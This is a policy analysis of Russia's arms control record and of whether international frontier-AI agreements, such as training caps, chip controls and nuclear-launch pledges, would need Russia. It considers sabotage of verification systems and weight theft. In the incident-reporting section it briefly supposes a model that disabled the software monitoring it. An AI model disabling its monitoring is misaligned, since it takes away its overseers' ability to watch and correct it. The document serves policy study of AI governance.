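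Putin complained as early as 2007 that countries near Russia were free to build missiles that only Russia and the United States had given up. China has since built hundreds of them. Russia therefore had an understandable reason to leave the INF Treaty, and it could have done so openly on six months' notice.

### Germs and nerve agents

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making and storing biological weapons, but it has no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries. Shortly after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly worked on weapons such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

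Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and agreed to mutual visits with the United States and Britain. The visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories.

The Soviet Union gained a great deal by cheating, because the United States had ended its own offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. But Soviet scientists widely assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections neither government could show that it was complying.

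The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for inspections. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the largest stockpile in the world, and finished destroying them in September 2017 under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The United States and European governments helped pay for the destruction, which made it less expensive for Russia to get rid of a dangerous stockpile it had inherited.

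Less than six months later, someone smeared a Novichok nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. Skripal survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found the perfume bottle that had held the poison. Britain charged Russian military intelligence officers, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Putin must have authorised the attack. In 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a similar agent, as the OPCW confirmed, and also survived. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks and denies having kept such weapons.

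The inspectors had verified, as governments asked, that Russia destroyed the stockpile it declared, but they had no practical way to find a few undeclared grams. The convention lets members demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, but no government has used this right, partly for fear of finding nothing.

### A treaty that Russia wants

Russia and China proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014. It would forbid placing weapons in orbit and using force against satellites. The draft has no provision for inspections, though a later protocol could add them. It would rule out American interceptors in orbit but let Russia build and store ground-launched missiles for attacking satellites.

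In November 2021 Russia tested such a missile on one of its own old satellites. The test left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter. A year later the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with Russia against, to call on states to stop destructive tests of this kind. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. It said the resolution should have covered all weapons in space. Russia then proposed one that did, but it failed by a vote of 7 to 7.

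American diplomats call the proposal propaganda, and it has helped Russia present the United States as the obstacle to an agreement. But the United States has declined to negotiate a binding treaty on any terms, so nobody knows what Russia would concede in serious talks.

### What Moscow holds against the West

Russian officials date the decline of arms control to June 2002, when the United States left the ABM Treaty. The next day, Russia renounced START II, which had not entered into force. Putin later justified the Poseidon torpedo and other new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defence.

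The United States says its missile defences are meant for countries such as Iran and North Korea. Its 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California could not stop a large Russian attack. But Russian planners worry about what the United States might build over decades, and Trump's Golden Dome plan, which includes interceptors in orbit, makes that concern more reasonable than it was in 2002.

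Moscow also accuses the West of violations. It said launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire cruise missiles banned by the INF Treaty. The United States denied this, but sixteen days after the treaty ended, it fired a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. Russia also complained that it could not confirm that the United States had permanently converted the 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers it no longer counted under New START. Both were legitimate technical disputes, not comparable to a hidden weapons programme.

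Several of the actions Russia resents most were legal. The United States left the ABM Treaty, which let either side withdraw on six months' notice. NATO members declined to ratify a 1999 revision of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended that treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023. An American withdrawal can give Moscow reason to doubt that limits will last, but it does not excuse a Soviet laboratory's violations of the Biological Weapons Convention decades earlier.

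### Three explanations

Analysts commonly explain Russia's behaviour in three ways: it seeks limits where it is behind, it keeps them where inspection works and both sides hold similar forces, or it uses talks to gain status and concessions.

| Case | Behind, so seeks limits | Inspection and similar forces | Status or concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Fits | Partly: satellites exposed the radar but did not deter it | Fits |
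| START and New START to 2022 | Partly: a race would have cost too much | Fits | Fits |
| New START suspension | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| INF Treaty | Partly: it feared the Pershing II | Fits | Does not explain the destruction |
| Biological convention | Does not fit | Fits: neither condition held | Partly |
| Chemical convention | Does not fit | Fits for the declared stockpile | Partly: others helped to pay |
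| Space proposals | Fits | Untested | Fits |

Russia's lag in military technology explains which arms control agreements it proposes better than which ones it obeys. Moscow wanted to restrict missile defence and weapons in orbit because it feared American technology. But it also accepted bans on chemical weapons, when it had the largest stockpile, and on biological weapons, when it was about to be far ahead.

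The second explanation best fits Russia's compliance record. Russia broke the biological convention, which had no inspections, and apparently tested the 9M729 after inspections under the INF Treaty had ended and while other countries were building such missiles. But the explanation doesn't account for 2023, when Putin suspended New START for reasons that had little to do with nuclear weapons, although inspections had worked and the two arsenals were still similar. Russia then stayed close to the limits even without inspections, probably because a large buildup would have been expensive and the United States could have matched it.

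The pursuit of status and concessions explains the suspension, but this explanation is too easy to apply, since almost any negotiation with Washington brings Moscow some prestige. It also does little to explain why a government would destroy 1,846 missiles.

The cases are also few, and their conditions overlap. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to both the INF Treaty and START when the Soviet economy was failing and relations with the West were improving. Inspections may have helped Moscow comply, or Moscow may have accepted inspections because it already intended to comply.

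### From missiles and laboratories to data centres and drones

A data centre large enough to train a frontier model has some of the features that made missiles countable. It stays in one place, needs a great deal of electricity and cooling, and shows up on satellite images. Its chips could carry identification numbers, as missiles did under New START.

But unlike a missile in a silo, chips have more than one use. The same chips can train a model above a legal limit or answer customers' questions, so an inspector who counted every chip would still not know what they had computed. States would need a way to confirm how much computing a training run used without exposing the model, much as the covers on the warheads let inspectors count them without learning their design.

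An exchange of data centre visits would also be lopsided. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors each saw an arsenal comparable to their own. Russia would have little to show in its data centres, but its inspectors could learn a lot abroad, including where the most valuable chips are and how their owners protect them.

Drone software raises the same problem as the Soviet laboratories, because the same equipment can be put to different uses. Equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a computer that follows a target chosen by an operator may also be able to choose one itself. An inspector could read the software on a sample of drones, but the army could install another version the next day. The sampling method that worked for missiles works only if the army can't change what is being inspected before the inspector arrives, or change it back within minutes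 afterwards.

In the dispute over the 9M729, Russia displayed a launch tube from which observers could not determine the missile's range. Observers would be just as unable to tell from a parked drone whether a person or software chooses its targets. American analysts relied on flight tests of the missile, and investigators of drones likewise learn most from how a weapon behaves in use and what they find in the wreckage. That evidence can expose a violation but would seldom arrive in time to prevent one, and Russia would dispute it, as it disputed the range of the 9M729 for years.

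The chemical weapons case is a warning both for arms control with Russia and for arms control for AI. Inspectors can verify that a state has given up 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and still miss a perfume bottle of nerve agent. Similarly, a large training run would be easier to detect than a stolen model on a few hard drives.

### Talks in late 2026

Russia and the United States have no regular talks on strategic weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Washington broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Since New START expired, the United States has asked for a better agreement that includes China. Kommersant reported that by August Moscow saw no point in offering further initiatives. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in September that talks were long overdue,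 according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). In October, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that officials from the two countries met only occasionally, on the margins of events such as UN General Assembly sessions, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva.

On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping held their countries' first three-way summit in Shenzhen, China. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It sets no date or limits, and its other points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. Putin acknowledged that it was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*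 (2026).

The next day Ryabkov said he saw no reason to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, although the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer. He added that it would be rash to treat security as only a matter of nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapon were appearing, Kommersant reported. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov was slightly more hopeful. He told journalists on 25 November that the three foreign ministries would continue the work and might return to nuclear risks, according to Life.ru.

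China is a large part of the difficulty because it has long refused to join cuts while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Trump told Fox News that Beijing would ask whether he was willing to give up 2,000 weapons. An analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) thought China had avoided committing to three-way negotiations. But the Arms Control Association noticed that Xi left out his government's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts first. That could signal some flexibility, or only a wish to keep the summit pleasant.

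AI came up before and during the summit, but the declaration does not mention it. A week earlier, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cited a South China Morning Post report that officials were working on a common commitment about AI in nuclear command. Ukraine and North Korea had largely dropped off the agenda because agreement on them looked unlikely. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) reported that the aim was an agreement to control the use of AI in nuclear command. After the summit, Putin said the three leaders had discussed AI's opportunities and threats, according to the parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta. Trump said separately that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails.

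No published account explains why the commitment was not made or which government held back. Russia had told the UN a year earlier that nuclear-armed states should discuss this subject among themselves, and at Shenzhen it had a chance to do so with the two that matter most to it. A pledge would have been easy to make, since nobody could have verified it. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin set a precedent in 1994 when they promised to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, a step either side could have reversed within minutes.

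Nothing suggests that the leaders discussed limits on training frontier models. According to RT, Putin told the press after the summit that AI should develop without creating security threats, but also that Russia had a global advantage in AI. If he believes that, he may see less need for limits than Russia's actual position in AI would justify. Or he may have wanted to sound like an equal of the other two leaders.

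### What the war and sanctions do to a bargain

Wars have not always stopped arms control. Richard Nixon signed the 1972 agreements in Moscow weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended any hope that the US Senate would approve the SALT II treaty, yet both sides broadly observed its limits until 1986.

The war in Ukraine interferes more directly with arms control. Russia has used inspections and talks as leverage over Western support for Kyiv. Ukrainian drones have struck Russia's strategic bombers, most damagingly in June 2025, so Russian officers now have more reason to fear that what foreign inspectors see at a base will reach Ukraine. They would have the same fear about inspections of drone factories and data centres, some of which Ukraine has already hit. An agreement that depends on on-site inspections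 would be very hard to conclude before the fighting stops. Governments could still count silos, and perhaps the largest data centres, from space.

Washington could offer Russia relief from sanctions, since most Russian companies can't trade with the West and Russia badly lacks advanced chips. Trump has rejected new sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Commercial bargaining is evidently moving faster than arms control. In October, Ryabkov reported that there was no strategic dialogue but spoke positively about a deal with the Americans on diesel.

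But Trump cannot deliver everything Moscow might want. American law gives Congress a say over lifting some sanctions, and his party lost control of Congress in November. A new treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The European Union sets its own sanctions, and its members have little reason to lift them in return for a Russian promise about AI while Russia is bombing Ukraine.

Chips would be an especially bad thing to offer Russia. If a government relaxed export controls to get Russia to sign a limit on AI training, it would give Russia the hardware it now lacks to exceed that limit. Some of the smaller modules would probably end up in drones. Paying for a specific, observable task is less risky. This worked for chemical weapons, where donors paid for plants that could only destroy the stockpile, but Russia has no comparable stock of AI that it would need help destroying.

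Putin has also gained some of what he might have sought through arms control. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute told Reuters that the Shenzhen summit had given Putin credibility and "escape from pariah status". Putin accepted no limits on missiles, warheads or drones to get this, so other governments have less to offer him in exchange for such limits.

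## Would a frontier AI agreement need Russia?

The United States and China could cap the largest training runs without Russia and lose little for two or three years. After that, Russia's absence would matter more each year, because training keeps getting cheaper and they would have to keep lowering the cap. Russia matters much less to an agreement on advanced chips, but an agreement on nuclear launch decisions would have to include it from the start.

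### Who belongs in the published proposals

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. Its researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

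An Executive Council would govern the coalition, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would set policy, amend the agreement and approve inspections of suspected sites at short notice. It would decide by consensus, so either country could veto any decision. The council could admit other states later, and any country could join the agreement without a council seat.

The articles on who governs, who inspects and who amends the text name only those two countries. Russia comes up in the discussion of precedents, such as the START treaties. Scher and colleagues justify the small council without discussing Russia separately. They argue that the two countries do most frontier development and that an agreement is easier to adjust when few states have to approve each change. They acknowledge that permanent members of the UN Security Council would join only if the agreement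 suited their security and economic interests, but they expect nearly every state to follow the two leaders, either to gain access to AI for permitted uses or because of pressure from sanctions.

Russia would be a hard test of that expectation. For any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present and approve it in writing. Sber's first open-weight GigaChat took about 2×10²³ operations, so the bank would have needed permission from both governments. GigaChat 3 Ultra, at an estimated 2 to 3×10²⁴, would have been illegal. To leave, a state would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. President Vladimir Putin would have to give up his demand for full Russian control of national models.

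Putin also seems to favour limits on how AI is used over limits on how it is trained. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he told the Valdai Club, a Russian foreign policy forum, that nobody could stop technical progress but that people had to recognise the consequences of using it, including in war.

Other proposals are less specific about membership. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft moratorium that borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both aim to include every state. Guerreschi, who leads a coalition of non-governmental organisations, campaigns for a treaty led by the United States and China and modelled on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. That model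 is awkward for anyone who hopes to work around Moscow, because the Soviet Union refused to give up the veto on punishing violators, as the plan required, and the plan failed in the Security Council.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that could exist without a treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and compares it to nuclear deterrence. A state that tries to gain dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example by cyberattack, which gives every major power a reason to hold back. A state can take part without frontier models of its own if it can damage someone else's, as Russia probably can. But Russia has no comparable project for others to threaten in return, so it could deter them this way without being deterred itself.

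Research on verifying AI agreements has a gap concerning countries that don't join. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking whether a claim is true, such as a party's claim to have complied. A country that never signed makes no such claim, so the members would have to watch it with satellites, spies and chip sales records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) assumes that well-resourced states will try to defeat the checks. It also notes that cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through strong export controls and very strong protection of model weights. Russian intelligence is one of the services most likely to try to breach that protection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies methods of both verification and enforcement,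 and a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement complicates enforcement more than verification.

### The case for starting with the United States and China

Supporters of a two-power start rely on three premises, and each holds only in part.

The United States and China have about nine tenths of the supercomputer performance that researchers have counted, so their governments could together stop nearly every large AI training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before another developer caught up. That developer would more likely be in France, South Korea or the Gulf than in Russia.

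But a country's share of the world's compute is a poor measure of what the country could do with it. Scher and colleagues make this point about unregistered chips, whose risk depends on their number as well as their share of the total. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is a tiny fraction of the world's stock, yet at full speed it would reach their cap of 10²⁴ operations in less than 12 days. The concentration of compute is therefore a good reason to leave Russia out of an agreement if the cap is high, but a weak one if the cap is low.

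The supply of new chips is even more concentrated than their ownership. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Whoever controls these two companies' exports can limit any country's access to new chips, even if that country refuses to sign an agreement.

This premise supports a slightly larger founding group, because Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cooperate. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules and inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Export controls also come too late for chips already sold. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and Russia would need only a small part of that number to train the models it can currently afford. The premise holds for new chips, because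 Russia cannot make its own, and even the 28-nanometre factories it hopes to have by 2030 would produce chips that the MIRI draft defines as advanced.

China's influence over Russia is the weakest of the three premises, although China has the means to exert it. Russian companies build on Chinese open-weight models, and most restricted chips reach Russia through China. Defense One (2025) reported that Putin told Sber in December 2024 to expand its AI work with China. A month later the two governments agreed on a declaration that provides for joint models and a working group on AI regulation.

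Beijing might not use this influence. Before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, China wanted Moscow and Washington to discuss the war in Ukraine between themselves, The Moscow Times reported, citing the South China Morning Post. A training cap would differ in that a Russian breach would undermine China's own agreement. Beijing could respond by withholding chips and new models, which would not require Moscow's cooperation. Beijing seems much less likely to force Russia to sign.

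There is also a practical argument for starting with just the United States and China. Trump and Xi held their third substantial meeting of the year at Shenzhen, while Trump and Putin had not met since Alaska in 2025, according to The Straits Times. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) described catastrophic AI risk as a top item for a meeting of the American and Chinese leaders. The day after the summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not act on its own in major operations, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп и Си Цзиньпин договорились об ограничениях ИИ в военных операциях* (2026). Bessent was speaking in a television interview, which is much weaker than a signed text, and his remark did not concern AI training. Still, the two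 leaders apparently reached an understanding on military AI in the same week that their joint declaration with Putin left AI out.

### What could Russia do from outside?

**Russia could host training that members forbid.** It lacks the chips and power for a very large run, but a low cap would also forbid smaller runs, which are easier to hide. Satellites reliably reveal sites with 10,000 H100s, but Scher and colleagues rate them as only somewhat useful for finding sites with 1,000. The MIRI draft also bans some AI research, and its drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. A country without the ban could try to hire those who wanted to continue. Moscow would have a motive to do so, for money and prestige, but few of these researchers are likely to move to a country at war that has already lost many of its own specialists. The effect on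 an agreement would probably be small under a high cap and considerable under a low one.

**Theft and release of model weights** is the more serious danger. Russia's hackers are able to steal a frontier model, and its armed forces and spies would find one useful. But Russia would get only what a member had already built, so the theft would not create the stronger model that the cap is meant to prevent.

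Publishing the weights would do more damage, because nobody could recall them. Members would then have to control how people everywhere run AI models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive than controlling training. Russia has a weaker motive to publish, since that would also give Ukraine the model. Moscow might still publish the weights to hurt an American company, or share them privately with a partner such as Iran. Russian membership would provide little protection, given the country's record of secretly breaking agreements. Better security at the companies would provide more, and it doesn't require Moscow's consent.

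**Sabotage** of frontier data centres by Russia would slow the same work that the cap limits, so the monitoring system is a better target for a country trying to wreck the agreement. If hackers altered the readings from a Chinese data centre so that it appeared to have carried out a banned run, the United States would have to decide whether China had cheated or been framed, and the dispute might end the agreement. Russia could want this, since close cooperation between the United States and China would leave it more isolated, but it would risk a breach with China if the Chinese government found out. The MIRI draft offers some protection by having each of the two governments run its own verification, so that a single false record would be checked against other evidence.

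Russia could **treat AI advances as a nuclear threat** without interfering with the agreement. Its planners already worry that better AI could expose their missiles to a disarming strike. A cap on American AI training would ease part of that fear, so Russia would benefit even if it had not signed the agreement, and it would have some reason not to interfere.

Nuclear weapons matter more for enforcement. As a last resort, the MIRI draft would allow members to sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of any state that was building superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. Its precedents for military action are Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. For North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb, the precedent is sanctions, which Scher and colleagues concede did not stop it. Before using force, members are supposed to try other steps, including an appeal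 to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The threat meant to deter other non-members would therefore be barely credible against Russia. This is the best argument for seeking at least Russia's informal consent.

### An example: a training cap without Russia

Suppose that in January 2027 the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations, which is probably close to the size of the largest runs of 2026. Russia refuses to join and keeps acquiring chips through intermediaries. For a single run, it can pool the equivalent of 3,000 H100s in the first year, 10,000 in the third and 20,000 in the fifth. These figures are generous to Russia, since 20,000 is about what its national supercomputing target for 2030 implies for the whole country. Each run lasts 100 days, with the chips working at 40 percent of full speed.

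Meanwhile, the compute needed to match a model trained at the cap on the agreement's first day falls. Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of eight months, which is roughly a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. The table also shows a slower rate, a factor of 1.5 each year, which might apply if members restricted research.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
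| Russia's largest run | 1.0×10²⁵ | 3.4×10²⁵ | 6.8×10²⁵ |
| Needed if the requirement falls threefold a year | 3.3×10²⁶ | 3.7×10²⁵ | 4.1×10²⁴ |
| Needed if it falls by a factor of 1.5 a year | 6.7×10²⁶ | 3.0×10²⁶ | 1.3×10²⁶ |

Russia's refusal to join is mainly a diplomatic nuisance. In the first year of the agreement, Russia has about a thirtieth of the compute it would need. It can adapt open-weight models for its army and intelligence services or try to steal better ones, but it could do both before the agreement.

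By the third year, at the faster rate, Russia can almost match the best models that existed when the agreement began. That does not yet defeat the cap, because the United States and China have had such models for three years. But one more improvement in method would take Russia past the level where those two countries stopped.

In the fifth year Russia has more than 16 times the compute it needs. If the members still used the full 10²⁷ operations, they could train far stronger models than Russia, but this would allow the growth in capability they wanted to prevent. To hold capability steady, they would have to divide the cap by three every year. By year five it would be about 4×10²⁴, and a Russian company could legally use more than 16 times as much compute in a training run as any American or Chinese company. Companies in the member states would point this out to their governments.

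Russia would thus start as a minor party and become a necessary participant within about five years, without ever building a frontier-sized data centre. The date depends on how well the members control Russia's supply of chips and the progress of training methods. If they stopped all new chips from reaching Russia, leaving it with 3,000, it would catch up with the first-day models a little after year four instead of year three. If they slowed progress in training methods to the lower rate, Russia would have only about half of what it needed in year five, even with 20,000 chips. Restricting research would therefore delay Russia longer than cutting off chips, although it is harder to verify and more objectionable.

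The calculation assumes that Russian engineers learn of every new method at once, which favours Russia. It also assumes steady progress, so it could underestimate Russia's capability if a new invention suddenly reduced the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

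The level of the cap matters as much as the rate. Russia would not need to wait to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, because a hundred H100s, which fit in 13 ordinary servers, could do so in about four months at full speed. An agreement that strict would need Russia's participation, or some way of policing Russia, from the first day.

### Designs that limit a spoiler

The protection with the fewest drawbacks is a rule that lets the agreement enter into force without Russia. The rule would do no harm if Russia joined anyway. The 1996 nuclear test ban required ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it is still not in force. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 states. It entered into force in April 1997 without Russia, which had the world's largest chemical weapons stockpile and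 ratified that November. A frontier AI agreement could require ratification only by the United States and China, and perhaps the main chipmaking countries.

**Majority voting** limits a member's ability to obstruct an agreement. In 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let its inspectors identify who had carried out an attack. Under a consensus rule, Russia alone could have blocked the decision.

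For frontier AI, however, neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let other countries outvote it on inspections of its own data centres. The MIRI draft is more realistic in giving a veto only to those two. If they later enlarged the draft's council to include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Russia could block any inspection of a suspected site, including on its own territory, because these inspections need consensus. One possible compromise is already in the draft, which lets the council invite selected states to its discussions and share sensitive information with them without giving them a vote. That would offer Moscow some of the status it wants, but also secrets that its intelligence services would value.

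**Later accession** worked for nuclear non-proliferation, though slowly. France and China had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, but did not join until 1992. In the example above, 22 years would be far too long, so the members would need to give Russia a reason to join sooner. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave countries a reason to join by restricting members' trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. Members of a frontier AI agreement could similarly deny outsiders advanced chips.

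The agreement's members would need to choose carefully what to offer Russia for joining, because it could keep any chips shipped there even if it later broke the rules. Access to computers in a monitored data centre abroad would be safer, since the members could switch it off. But Russia would have reason to distrust an offer that its rivals could withdraw at any moment, and since it complains of technological dependence, it may prefer to do without.

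A **separate US-Russian nuclear channel** would deal with Russia's main security concern outside the AI agreement. Negotiators could discuss missile defences and long-range weapons, which they can count, and the use of AI in warning and launch systems. China would probably welcome the separation. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted by Cole, thinks Beijing sees three-way nuclear talks as unfair to its interests.

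China's behaviour in 2024 suggests that talks between equals can work where a larger meeting fails. In September, China did not sign the Seoul REAIM summit's text, which called for human control over "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, and the organisers had not invited Russia, according to Fortune (2024). Two months later, Xi made his narrower pledge with Joe Biden. Russia, which wants recognition as a nuclear equal, might also prefer to make such a promise with the United States than to sign a text that others wrote.

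Under this design, Moscow could use the nuclear channel as leverage on other issues, as it did when it suspended New START because of Ukraine. The members would therefore have to keep the AI agreement legally independent of the channel, so that inspections of American and Chinese data centres would continue if Russia walked out of nuclear talks.

### Five agreements compared

Two governments can agree between themselves to cap the largest training runs, so Russia can block a cap only if they choose to negotiate it in a forum that requires consensus. Russia matters less the higher the cap is and the sooner it expires.

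Russia matters least to **controls on advanced chips and data centres**. It makes no such chips, so it cannot supply other countries outside the agreement. It could still smuggle in chips for its own use and refuse to let inspectors into its data centres, but the controls would be meant partly to limit what such a country could get, and they do not need its agreement.

**A pledge to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions**, by contrast, would need Russia to achieve its purpose, which is to prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war. Russia and the United States hold nearly nine tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, so exempting either would leave too much of the danger in place. Russia could not stop others from making the pledge, though, and an American or Chinese promise would still make that country's own launch decisions safer. Governments seeking Russia's agreement could cite Putin's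 own statements. At the Valdai Club he called the limits of AI in war a question of humanity's survival, according to Life.ru, and said that the world must agree on rules for AI in time, as RIA Novosti reported. Since nobody could verify a pledge, its value would lie mainly in the orders and procedures that a government adopted to honour it.

Russia can veto **rules on autonomous weapons** in the CCW but not in a separate treaty. Neither kind of treaty would restrain the fighting in Ukraine unless Russia accepted it.

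**Shared incident reports and safety standards** would lose little without Russia. If a company discovered that its model had disabled the software monitoring it, for example, it could warn other companies to check their own models. American and Chinese companies have the most to report. A Russian report would occasionally help, especially if it concerned a widely used open-weight model. But incident reports can also describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so members might prefer to share the details only with governments they trust.

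Russia could block common standards in the G20 or support rival ones. In July 2026 it signed an agreement with China and more than 25 other countries to create the World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to Sputnik's *Russia, China, 25 More States Sign Agreement* (2026). A rival standard would matter because of China's models, whether or not Russia signed it.

| Agreement | Can Russia block it? | Can Russia defeat it from outside? | Cost of leaving Russia out | Russia's role |
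|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap or pause on the largest training runs | No, if the United States and China agree on it directly | Not at first; increasingly after about three years, or at once if the cap is very low | Low at first, then rising | Minor party that could become necessary |
| Controls on advanced chips and data centres | No | Unlikely; it can smuggle for itself but cannot supply others | Low | Minor party, and a target of the controls |
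| Pledge to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions | Only a joint pledge that includes it | Yes, by automating its own forces | High | Necessary participant |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Yes in the CCW, no in a separate treaty | Largely, as far as the war in Ukraine is concerned | High for the war, moderate for exports and other armies | Spoiler, and necessary for restraint in Ukraine |
| Shared incident reports and safety standards | Only in bodies that work by consensus, such as the G20 | Hardly | Low | Minor party |
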